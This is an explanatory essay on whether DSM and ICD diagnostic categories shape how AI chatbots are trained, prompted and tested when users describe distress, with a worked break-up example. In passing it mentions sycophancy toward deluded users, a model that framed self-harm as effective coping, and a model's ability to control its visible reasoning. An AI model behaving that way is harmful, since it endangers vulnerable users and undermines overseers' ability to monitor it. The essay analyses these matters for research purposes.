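# Psychiatric diagnoses as an unstated target for AI chatbots that respond to distress

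## What is a diagnostic category, and how could it become a chatbot's target?

Psychiatric diagnosis sorts mental ill-health into named disorders. Most of the names come from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (currently DSM-5-TR, published in 2022) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (currently ICD-11). Each disorder in these manuals is a diagnostic category, whose criteria a person either meets or does not meet. Clinicians use the categories to choose treatments, insurers to decide what to pay for, and researchers to decide whom to study.

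People now also describe their troubles to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer in ordinary language. Diagnostic categories may have become a target for these chatbots, meaning something that developers in effect train, instruct or grade them to get right. Such a target may not exist, but if it does, developers could have set it without announcing it or even noticing.

Suppose a person types: "I've slept badly and felt empty for three weeks, ever since we broke up." A psychiatrist might hear two symptoms of depression and a duration, and ask about other symptoms. Another listener might hear distress, which here means emotional suffering of any kind or degree. That listener would wonder how bad the nights are and whether they are getting better, and would care less about whether the person has a disorder. A friend would probably ask about the break-up: who ended it,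 whether the two still share a flat, whether there is anyone to spend the weekend with. All these readings can be right at once, but each suggests a different way for a chatbot to begin its answer.

### How many people write to chatbots about distress

Estimates of chatbot use for emotional support range from under 3% to more than half. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI* (2026). One in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five adults under 30. In a survey by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 16% of US adults said they had sought mental health information from AI in the past year. In May, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reported a figure of 27% of adult internet users, but this included social and personal uses of every sort, and 39% of that group had at some time chatted with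 AI because they were bored or busy with a chore.

Some surveys count only people who already use AI, which raises the share. Among the 584 adult users in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, 29.3% had turned to a general-purpose model for emotional support or coping advice, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. The highest figure is from a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help manage "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs" (Open Minds, *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*). The lowest is from England, where 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students reported using chatbots for mental health support. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that nearly all of those students were also getting help from friends, family or professionals.

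Age, country and year explain some of this spread, but the definition of mental health use can also change the estimate greatly on its own. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study in which McBain and colleagues used one classifier to apply two definitions to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. When they required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of the conversations counted as mental health use. When they required only that mental health content be present, 4.90% did, 23 times as many. The gap between these percentages is more reliable than the percentages themselves, which are imprecise because human coders confirmed only about two-thirds of what the classifier flagged, and because people who let their chats become public may not be typical.

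It is hard to say whether the break-up message would count under the narrow definition. That depends on whether feeling empty for three weeks after a separation is a psychological problem, and whether mentioning it to a chatbot is seeking help. The classifier scored messages on four things, including clinical terminology, so a message that said "depressed" would presumably have been more likely to count than one that said "empty".

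### What the manuals require

DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 define many of their categories in the same way. A person must have a minimum number of symptoms from a list for a minimum duration, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or impair the person's work, relationships or other important parts of life. There are also exclusions, such as when a drug or a physical illness accounts for the symptoms.

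For major depression the DSM list has nine entries, which *Depression sum-scores don't add up* sets out:

1. depressed mood
2. markedly less interest or pleasure
3. a rise or fall in weight or appetite
4. insomnia or sleeping too much
5. physical agitation or slowing
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or inappropriate guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

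A person must have at least five of the nine symptoms nearly every day over the same two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood or loss of interest. ICD-11 also requires five symptoms over two weeks but adds a tenth, hopelessness, to the list.

The break-up message suggests two symptoms on the list, and the diagnosis requires five. Feeling empty is one of DSM-5's examples of depressed mood, bad sleep probably means insomnia, and three weeks is longer than the two-week minimum. The person doesn't mention appetite, energy, guilt, concentration, thoughts of death or whether they are still getting to work, so nobody could make or rule out the diagnosis from this message alone.

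The break-up itself does not count towards the diagnosis. Older psychiatry separated "reactive" depression, which followed some event, from "endogenous" depression, which seemed to come from within. As *Toward psychiatry as a ‘human’ science of mind* recounts, the third edition of the DSM (DSM-III, 1980) dropped this distinction and put depressions with similar symptoms in one category, whatever had triggered them. DSM-IV still made an exception for the first two months after a death, but not for break-ups. DSM-5 removed that exception, though a note in the manual allows for clinical judgement about normal reactions to a serious loss.

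The rule also lets in very different people. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of nine symptoms, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and one way to have all nine, which makes 256. Some of these combinations contain neither core symptom and so do not qualify. A person with neither would need five or more of the remaining seven, and there are 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 ways to manage that. Subtracting 29 from 256 leaves 227 combinations that all earn the same diagnosis. (The same sum for ICD-11's ten symptoms comes to 638 − 93 = 545.)

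Two people diagnosed with major depression can have only one symptom in common. One might have depressed mood, disturbed sleep, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration. The other might have loss of interest, disturbed sleep, weight loss, agitation and thoughts of death. Even their shared symptom may differ, because insomnia and oversleeping count as the same symptom. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) reports that splitting such compound symptoms into their parts raises the number of qualifying combinations to as many as 10,377.

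Real patients resemble one another more than these counts of permitted combinations suggest. In the large American treatment trial that Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues reanalysed, 2,496 patients met the criteria on a detailed symptom scale. Of these, 93% had sad mood and 91% had insomnia, so at least 84% had both, and pairs of patients with almost nothing in common must be rare. But symptoms still vary widely. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients that found 170 of the 227 combinations. In their own data, even the 1,053 patients who also met the criteria for "melancholic" depression, a subgroup meant to be more uniform, had 646 different profiles across the symptoms of depression and melancholia.

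### Why the lists exist, and what people take them for

The first two editions of the DSM were short and gave little guidance on how to reach a diagnosis. One result, according to Hyman (2010) in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, was that schizophrenia appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain in the 1970s. By then psychiatrists had lithium, which works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia, so a wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong drug. DSM-III addressed the problem with explicit criteria that had been field-tested for reliability, meaning how consistently different clinicians reach the same diagnosis (usually measured with a statistic called kappa). One criterion for schizophrenia was six months of continuous illness. American psychiatrists had also been giving the diagnosis to people with shorter illnesses, and once they stopped, the difference between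 the two countries disappeared.

Hyman points out that the six-month threshold had no empirical basis, and ICD-10 settled on one month. A clear cut-off helps clinicians agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that the category is valid, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Hyman also objects that the impairment requirement mixes a measure of severity into a list of symptoms and denies clinical status to people whose illness is early or mild, without answering critics who think psychiatry medicalises ordinary life.

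His main subject is reification, which means treating a category made for practical use as if it were a thing that exists in people and causes their symptoms. *ADHD and reification* compares it to the "nominal fallacy", the belief that naming something explains it. Saying that the person in the example feels empty and sleeps badly because they have depression mostly restates the symptoms, since the manual defines depression by such symptoms. *From diagnosis to dialogue* adds that the name places the trouble inside the individual and leaves out its context, which in the example is the break-up. It calls this habit "disorderism".

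Hyman directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, and his evidence comes largely from that job. Most researchers he dealt with knew that the DSM categories were provisional, but used them because grant reviewers and journal editors generally required it. He calls the manual an "epistemic prison" because its diagnoses "controlled the research questions they could ask, and perhaps, even imagine". His best example is schizophrenia. Much of the lasting disability in that illness comes from problems with memory and the control of thought, which existing drugs barely touched. DSM-IV did not mention those problems. The US Food and Drug Administration took the manual to be the consensus of the field, and held that it could not on its own accept them as something a new drug might treat. Changing that required a series of special meetings between government, universities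 and industry. The obstacle had arisen because everyone relied, reasonably enough, on the same list, not because any official had decided that memory was unimportant.

Hyman does not think the categories are inventions, because schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, autism and some others look much alike across countries and centuries and run in families. He wants to keep a shared language, but suspects that a dimensional model, which places people on continuous scales, would suit many disorders better than a yes-or-no diagnosis. The family evidence is weaker for depression than for the other disorders he tabulates. He puts its heritability at 0.35, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for schizophrenia. Depression is also the category that the break-up message most readily brings to mind.

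### From a label to a target

Hyman was writing about grants and drugs. Something similar could happen with a chatbot, because diagnostic categories could enter at several points in its development.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, people or other models then write and rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that rate well. The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may also run a safety classifier, a separate program that checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal intent, and can change how the chatbot responds. Throughout this process, the developer runs evaluations, which are sets of test conversations with a rule for scoring the replies. AI companies often keep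 customers' conversations to train new versions, Newsday reports.

A diagnostic label can enter at any of these points, most likely through a questionnaire. Suppose a team wants a classifier that detects when users are depressed. It needs labelled examples, so it collects writing from volunteers and has each of them fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question form. The team labels everyone above a certain score "depressed". The nine questions closely follow the nine DSM criteria, as *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms* shows by setting them side by side. The same paper suggests that people describing depression in their own words may focus more on low mood and loss of interest than on, say, appetite or restlessness. A classifier trained on PHQ-9 scores therefore learns the DSM's idea of depression, which may differ from the volunteers'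 own. If another team later uses that classifier to choose training conversations or grade a chatbot's replies, the DSM list becomes part of the chatbot's target, even if nobody on the second team has ever opened the manual. This example is hypothetical, but researchers do train programs to estimate depression from text, and *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* starts from the DSM-5 rule.

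"Diagnosis is an unstated target" can be a strong claim or a much weaker one. The strong claim is that developers, knowingly or not, reward a chatbot for matching diagnoses. If so, at some point in training or testing, a reply to the break-up message that mentions depression gets a higher score than an equally kind reply that asks about the break-up. Such a chatbot would probably hint at disorders too readily. The hint itself could affect the user, because people sometimes change in response to being classified (the philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect).

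The weak claim is that diagnoses organise the data and the tests. A developer might write test conversations about depression, psychosis and eating disorders, and score the replies for warmth and safety, with no credit for naming a condition. Nothing in this scoring pushes the chatbot to diagnose. The risk is that nobody writes tests for people who fit no diagnostic category, such as someone who is miserable after a break-up. This gap could be harmless if the same qualities make a good reply to a depressed person and to a sad one.

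A chatbot's answers alone cannot settle the matter. A model's initial training text includes many leaflets, textbooks and forum posts in which emptiness and sleeplessness appear near the word "depression". A model could learn to suggest depression from that text alone, even if post-training never rewarded it and no test included a diagnosis. Supporting either claim requires examining the instructions, the training data and the scoring rules.

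## Where do diagnostic categories enter the making of a chatbot?

Developers publish little about how they train chatbots. They describe tests and instructions in some detail, but reveal less about scoring rules and almost never list training data. So the evidence that diagnostic categories shape a chatbot is direct at some stages of development and circumstantial at others.

### Datasets that label people

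A researcher who wants a program to recognise depression in writing needs samples from people who have it. Medical records are hard to get, so researchers have mostly used substitutes.

One substitute is what people write about themselves online. In 2017 Andrew Yates, Arman Cohan and Nazli Goharian searched Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Their dataset, RSDD, contains about 9,000 people who made such a statement and 107,000 controls who did not. The researchers removed posts that mentioned depression or came from mental health forums, so that a program would have to tell the groups apart by how they wrote about other subjects. A year later Cohan and colleagues extended the method to nine conditions, including anxiety, autism and schizophrenia, in a dataset called SMHD. They matched these conditions to headings in DSM-5.

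The label in these datasets shows only that a person once wrote that they had a diagnosis. To be labeled, someone must have seen a clinician (or say they have), accepted the diagnosis and been willing to tell strangers about it. A severely depressed person who has never seen a doctor and never writes about their depression counts as a control. The label also applies to all of a person's posts, even if they were diagnosed ten years earlier and recovered long ago.

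The other substitute is a questionnaire score. For the DAIC-WOZ dataset, researchers at the University of Southern California recorded 189 interviews between volunteers and Ellie, an animated interviewer which a person controlled from another room. The depression labels come from the PHQ-8 questionnaire, the PHQ-9 without its question about thoughts of death. Volunteers scored eight symptoms from 0 to 3 by how often each had bothered them over the past two weeks, and anyone with a total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as depressed.

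This score measures how much recent trouble a person reports. It doesn't account for whether the symptoms disrupt the person's life or have a physical cause, and it doesn't require either core symptom, low mood or loss of interest. Someone with 3 points each for sleep, tiredness and appetite and 1 for concentration reaches 10 without either, but would not meet the DSM-5 criteria for the diagnosis. The person who wrote the break-up message would probably get 3 points for mood and 3 for sleep, a total of 6, so the label would depend on questions the message doesn't answer.

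Some of this material has been used to train chatbots. Kailai Yang and colleagues trained MentaLLaMA, an open research model, on a collection of existing social media datasets about mental health. We can only guess whether anything similar went into ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which is too general to show whether RSDD was included.

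### A benchmark built from the DSM

Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MENTALBENCH* that self-reported labels are a poor basis for testing diagnostic judgement because no clinician has checked them. For their own benchmark, they worked with psychiatrists to turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a knowledge graph, a network that links each disorder to its symptoms (84 in all) and stores the minimum number of symptoms and their duration. The graph also has 87 entries for pairs of disorders that clinicians may need to tell apart, each with a rule for doing so. For major depression and bipolar disorder, the rule is to check whether the manic symptoms amount to a manic episode.

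To make a test case, a program draws a set of symptoms from the graph and adds personal details such as demographics. A language model then writes the case up in 150 to 200 words without naming the disorder. Song and colleagues used three models for the writing, so that no one model's style would dominate, and produced 24,750 cases of four types:

| Type of case | Number | What the case contains | Correct answer |
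|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chart | 1,725 | Enough symptoms to meet the DSM-5 criteria | The disorder |
| Patient's own account | 3,450 | Core symptoms, but too few for a diagnosis | The disorder |
| Ambiguous | 6,525 | Symptoms that fit two disorders | Both disorders |
| Unambiguous | 13,050 | The same, plus a detail that decides between them | One disorder |

The patients' own accounts most resemble what people type into a chatbot. A case of major depression in this group might include three symptoms when the manual requires five. Song and colleagues left out the rest on purpose, because patients tend to describe their main complaint and skip other symptoms. The model then chooses among four disorders. It is marked correct for choosing "major depression" and cannot answer that the person may not have a disorder.

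That is a fair assumption about someone who has already come to a psychiatrist, but much less fair about the person who wrote the break-up message, who reports two symptoms and an obvious reason for them. If a developer used this part of the benchmark as a training reward, the model would learn to fill in the missing symptoms and name the disorder, as described in the strong claim.

There is no sign that a major developer has done this. Song and colleagues ran MentalBench on finished models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The healthcare chapter of Anthropic's system card reports scores on two general medical benchmarks, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, but none on a test of psychiatric diagnosis. MentalBench shows how easily a test can assume that everyone who describes symptoms has a disorder. Its answer key comes from the same rules that generated its cases, so a high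 score would show that a model can apply DSM-5, whether or not DSM-5 divides people up correctly.

### OpenAI's taxonomies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is the clearest account of a company sorting distress into types. It describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote "taxonomies", detailed internal guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad ways of answering them. The company used these guides both to train the model and to track its performance, so any categories in them are part of the model's target.

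The guides covered three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on AI, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that crowds out other people or obligations. OpenAI began the first area with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies and tend to be intense and serious. Depression had no area of its own because, the company said, its work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute form of depression, and the clinicians it consulted approved the choice.

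These areas correspond only loosely to diagnoses. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, occurs in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and some severe depressions, and after some drugs. Mania is part of the definition of bipolar disorder, but it is an episode, not a disorder in itself. Suicidal intent can accompany many diagnoses or none, and emotional reliance on a chatbot appears in neither manual. OpenAI seems to have sorted conversations by how badly they could go, so a person who is depressed but not suicidal fits none of the three areas, and neither does the person who wrote the break-up message.

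OpenAI estimated how common each area was in ChatGPT's traffic, and scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area:

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Replies that complied, August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
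| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the rates had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same person can be counted in both groups.

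The estimates are shaky, as OpenAI acknowledges, because rare things are hard to count. If 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it would flag about 1,000 people by mistake, more than the 700 who show signs. A small change in the detector's error rate could change the estimate a lot.

The rise from 27% to 92% needs careful interpretation because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, according to its companion document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A low first score was therefore almost guaranteed, and it is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. OpenAI found smaller improvements with other methods. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o counted 39% fewer undesired replies in the mental health conversations, though they agreed with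 one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

The test that produced the 27% and 92% figures is called "mental health", but OpenAI defines it as covering signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. A model could score 100% and still respond clumsily to grief, insomnia or worry.

The scoring rule gives no obvious credit for diagnosis. According to OpenAI, another language model grades each reply on whether it avoided content that the company's policy disallows. In OpenAI's published example of a good reply, the user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, a classic symptom of psychosis. The chatbot tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests a breathing exercise and offers a crisis line. It never uses the word "psychosis", although OpenAI used that category to find the conversation and to decide what a good answer would be.

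People also bring categories into this work. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. The company also set out to recruit specialists in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health, according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Clinicians are trained in diagnostic categories, and some of that training presumably shows in the replies they write and prefer, though many are also good at talking to sad people without diagnosing them.

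### From the state of the user to the course of a conversation

OpenAI kept all three areas when it tested GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The tests typically used very long conversations in which an earlier model had already answered badly. OpenAI's next substantial change came in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with danger that is apparent only across several messages or conversations. For example, a question about medication can look harmless without knowing what the same user wrote the day before.

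For such cases, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. The work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI reports that in tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

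None of these three concerns is a psychiatric disorder, and harm to others need not involve a mental health problem at all. The model now has to judge what a person might do, which is further from diagnosis than judging whether they are psychotic. A safety summary could still reintroduce a diagnosis if it said that a user "appears depressed" instead of recording that they "wrote on Tuesday that they wanted to die". That label would then carry over into the next conversation. OpenAI describes the summaries as factual, so it presumably wants them to record what users said. In its own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality.

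OpenAI then widened its tests. Its August 2026 system card update includes mental health benchmarks in which simulated users put pressure on the model. In September it released a public benchmark made with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents the benchmark as filling a gap, saying that most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and revealed little about the other concerns people bring to a chatbot, such as everyday stress or a difficult relationship. The break-up message is an example of such a concern.

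### What Anthropic tests

Anthropic, which makes Claude, divides the subject in much the same way. Its account of its work on user wellbeing, which covers the Claude 4.5 models, concentrates on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, which is especially risky when a user has delusions. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers. To help define "appropriate", it uses people's stated preferences and examples it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. Its in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. On the Claude website, a classifier scans for signs of suicide or self-harm and, when it finds them, displays a banner with sources of help.

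The mental health chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 has one heading for suicide and self-harm and another for disordered eating. For each, the company tests whether the model answers risky requests safely and whether it refuses harmless ones. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another Claude model playing the user, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one Anthropic uses on its website. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points), but the difference is larger, so the system prompt evidently improves the model's responses in these conversations a great deal.

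"Disordered eating" is a looser term than "eating disorder" and includes someone who asks for a dangerously low calorie target, whether or not that person meets the criteria for anorexia. Anthropic reports no comparable test for sadness, anxiety or grief. It notes that some of its suicide tests include ambiguous messages, such as indirect expressions of distress, but the concern in those tests is that the person may be in danger.

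Outside evaluators have adopted similar categories, and the companies' priorities are becoming the field's. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants, which used more than 50,000 simulated conversations and focused on suicidal ideation, psychosis and mania. The evaluation drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support.

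### What Claude's instructions allow

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its website and apps. According to the 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude "cannot diagnose any individual, including the person, with any mental health condition". Claude may suggest that the person see a doctor or psychiatrist for a diagnosis.

The same prompt gives Claude instructions for several conditions. If someone seems to be unknowingly experiencing "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved and share its concerns openly. (Dissociation is a feeling of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings.) If someone shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no exact diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic also asks Claude to stay alert for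 "any mental health issues that might only become clear as a conversation develops".

Fable 5, a more capable model, has had a stricter rule since its release in June. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) prohibits Claude from naming a diagnosis that the person has not disclosed, and gives "depression" as its example. Attributing someone's state to a condition they haven't mentioned counts as a diagnosis "even when phrased conversationally". The rule also appears in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), dated 1 September.

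Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude could probably reply to the break-up message that several weeks of emptiness and bad sleep can be a sign of depression, since it may use psychological terms where they are relevant and such a reply stops short of a diagnosis. Under the Fable prompts, it could describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist, but it could use the word "depression" only if the user had used it first.

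The rules have not become steadily stricter. Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, but its July prompt, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), already lacked the stricter rule. By 30 October the company had added other lines to the prompt, including one that discourages "safety assessment questions" when Claude suspects a crisis. Yet in September the reviewers in Anthropic's system card had counted the new model's greater likelihood of asking users directly about suicidal thoughts as an improvement. The system card and the prompt concern different models, but Anthropic does not seem to have settled on how much a chatbot should probe.

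Anthropic may have written the rule against naming depression because the model had been doing it. The company has not said so, but it has given this kind of reason for another line in the prompt. Before Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic's testers found that the model sometimes treated self-harm as an effective way of coping, so the company added an instruction against this, which appears in the September prompt but not the June one. If the rule about diagnoses has a similar origin, the underlying model had some tendency to suggest them, which could have come from its initial training text or from post-training.

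The prompts also don't apply when other companies build products on Claude through its programming interface, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic adds unpublished blocks of text to the prompts for features such as memory and web search. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

### Why a ban on naming a diagnosis leaves the question open

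A rule about what Claude may write doesn't determine how it arrives at its answer. A hospital receptionist may not diagnose anyone, but still sends people with chest pain to the front of the queue. That requires a rough category, "possible heart attack", even if the receptionist never says it aloud. Claude is in a similar position when it has to respond to mania but not to ordinary excitement. Something in the model must separate the two, but it could be a loose association between sleepless nights, grand plans and trouble ahead rather than anything like the DSM's definition.

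Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, could investigate this by giving a model many messages like the one about the break-up and checking whether they can read "depression" from its internal activity even when the reply avoids the word. Because a model can represent something without using it, they would then have to suppress the representation and see whether the replies changed, perhaps with fewer suggestions to see a doctor. The mental health chapter of Anthropic's system card reports only on what the model wrote and describes no such experiment.

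If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, reading that reasoning would be easier. A line such as "this sounds like depression" would be good evidence that the model was using the category, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model may be able to control what appears in its reasoning. Fable 5.1 is among the most capable models that Anthropic has tested at doing this.

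### How medical regulation rewards a named condition

Companies that sell software as a treatment have a more explicit reason to use diagnostic categories. In the United States, they must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which disease or condition the product is meant to treat, and in which patients. This statement, the "indications for use", affects whom a company recruits for its trials, what it measures and what it may advertise.

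The mental health apps that the FDA has cleared follow the diagnostic manuals closely. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn for symptoms of major depressive disorder in adults who take antidepressants, DaylightRx for generalised anxiety disorder, and SleepioRx for chronic insomnia. None of them is a generative AI chatbot.

When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any. The agency began with a diagnostic category, asking the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depressive disorder. Other scenarios included a non-prescription version and one that would make the diagnosis itself. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot scheme for digital health devices, alongside a Medicare payment programme whose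 mental health part covers depression and anxiety.

A break-up is not a medical indication. A developer who wanted to help people through one could either recruit only those who meet the criteria for depression and measure success with the PHQ-9, or avoid making medical claims. The FDA does not enforce its medical device rules on low-risk products that promote only general wellness, such as managing stress, a policy it reissued in January 2026. A claim to treat an anxiety disorder would bring the same product under those rules.

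General-purpose chatbots take the second course, which gives their makers a reason to avoid mentioning diagnoses. Anthropic states in its system card that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition." This wording is close to the legal definition of a medical device, which depends on whether a product is intended for diagnosis or treatment. The same law that leads the maker of a therapy app to choose a disorder probably makes OpenAI and Anthropic wary of naming one, though no company has said that it forbids diagnoses for this reason, and there are also good clinical reasons to forbid them.

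### Which claim the record supports

The strong claim needs a scoring rule that rewards a chatbot for matching a diagnosis. MentalBench has such a rule, but it was built to evaluate models, not to train them. What OpenAI and Anthropic have published is evidence against the claim, since their tests grade safety and support, and the Fable prompts forbid the behaviour the claim predicts. The taxonomies and most of the detailed scoring guides remain private and could include a reward for naming disorders, though it would be odd for Anthropic to reward this in training and then forbid it in the prompt.

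A narrower version of the strong claim is more plausible. Training on OpenAI's first area probably rewards recognising psychosis, even if it never rewards naming it, because a model that has to answer a delusional user differently from an imaginative one does better if it can tell them apart. There is no sign that training rewards recognising depression, even indirectly.

The weak claim fits the record better, but it overstates the manuals' influence. Fear of the worst outcomes probably explains more of what these chatbots learn about distress than any diagnostic manual does. Tests did concentrate on a few types of crisis, and until recently they largely left out people with ordinary troubles. Psychosis, mania and disordered eating are categories from psychiatry. But suicide, self-harm, emotional reliance and harm to others were included because they are dangerous, and a company would have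 had reason to start with most of them even without the DSM. OpenAI also had a legal reason. By February 2026 a California court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and OpenAI expected more to follow.

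## What do chatbots do when someone describes distress?

Three studies from November 2026 sent chatbots many versions of a message, changing one detail at a time, and counted what changed in the replies. This method shows how chatbots behave, whereas system prompts and test results show what developers want from them. None of the studies asked a model for a diagnosis, although some of the messages already named a disorder.

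### Replies to a single symptom

In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied when chatbots make a referral, meaning they suggest that the user contact a professional, a doctor or a helpline. They used two questionnaires common among psychologists, the Beck Depression Inventory and the Beck Anxiety Inventory, which each grade 21 symptoms from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe). They rewrote each grade of each symptom as a remark someone might type, in five wordings, for a total of 840 prompts (42 symptoms × 4 grades × 5 wordings). For insomnia, grade 0 is "I've been sleeping well", grade 1 is tossing and turning, grade 2 is lying awake for an hour before the alarm, and grade 3 is lying awake for a long time in the middle of the night.

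The researchers sent the prompts to eight models. Six were small models that anyone can download, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The other two, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are cheaper models from commercial families. Another language model then judged whether each of the 6,720 replies mentioned a mental health professional, a doctor or other healthcare worker, or a helpline number. To check the judge, a team member with training in psychology labelled 336 replies without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was between 0.83 and 0.90. The judge's main weakness was missing about a fifth of the helpline numbers the human had found.

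In every model, the share of replies with a referral of some kind rose with each grade of severity, but most of the rise came between grade 0 and grade 1. Benson and colleagues tested each step between grades with a regression that controlled for the symptom. The first step was statistically significant in all eight models, both for referrals to therapists and for referrals to doctors. The later steps were significant in only some models, and rarely for referrals to doctors.

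Four of the eight models (Gemma, Mistral, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Mini) gave helpline numbers fairly often, while the other four, including Claude Haiku 4.5, seldom did. When prompts implied suicidal thoughts, nearly all replies contained a referral, but the models still differed in how often they gave helplines. GPT-5 Mini always gave one and rarely mentioned a therapist, whereas Llama, Qwen and OLMo mentioned therapists more often than helplines. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports worse results from other research, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

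A helpline number is also easy to miss. The average reply was 358 words long, and the first helpline came about two-thirds of the way through. When Gemma gave one, it came after an average of 885 words.

All eight models referred people to doctors more often for bodily symptoms, such as dizziness or a pounding heart, and to therapists and helplines more often for emotional ones, such as guilt or hopelessness. This is often sensible, since a pounding heart may be a heart problem. All eight were also more likely to make some referral for a bodily symptom than for an emotional one. Benson and colleagues suggest that the models may treat bodily symptoms as more severe. It could also be that dizziness is clearly something to see a doctor about, while feeling like a failure calls for a conversation first.

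The break-up message includes a symptom of each kind, because the study counts insomnia as bodily. A chatbot that followed this pattern might mention both a doctor and a therapist before asking about the break-up.

### Does the jump come from a category or from caution?

Diagnostic categories have thresholds, such as the five symptoms the DSM requires for depression. A referral rate that jumps at one point and then levels off looks a bit like such a threshold.

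But the jump comes too early. One mild symptom falls well short of the five the manual requires. A model that applied the manual's criteria would hold back at grade 1 and react more strongly as the problem got worse or lasted longer.

Ordinary caution explains the jump better. A chatbot can't see the person, a referral adds only a sentence or two, and a developer probably expects more blame for a missing referral than for an unnecessary one. So it makes sense to mention a professional at the first sign of trouble. The first of the four grades, "I've been sleeping well," is also the only one that isn't a complaint, so a friend's reply would change most between the first and second grades too.

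The levelling-off is less marked than it first appears. Each model saw only 210 prompts per grade, too few to detect a small rise reliably. Benson and colleagues later repeated the test with extra context around the symptom, which gave them five or ten times as much data. After the large first rise, the later rises were about as small as before, but at grades 2 and 3 they were now statistically significant for most models, both for referrals overall and for referrals to therapists.

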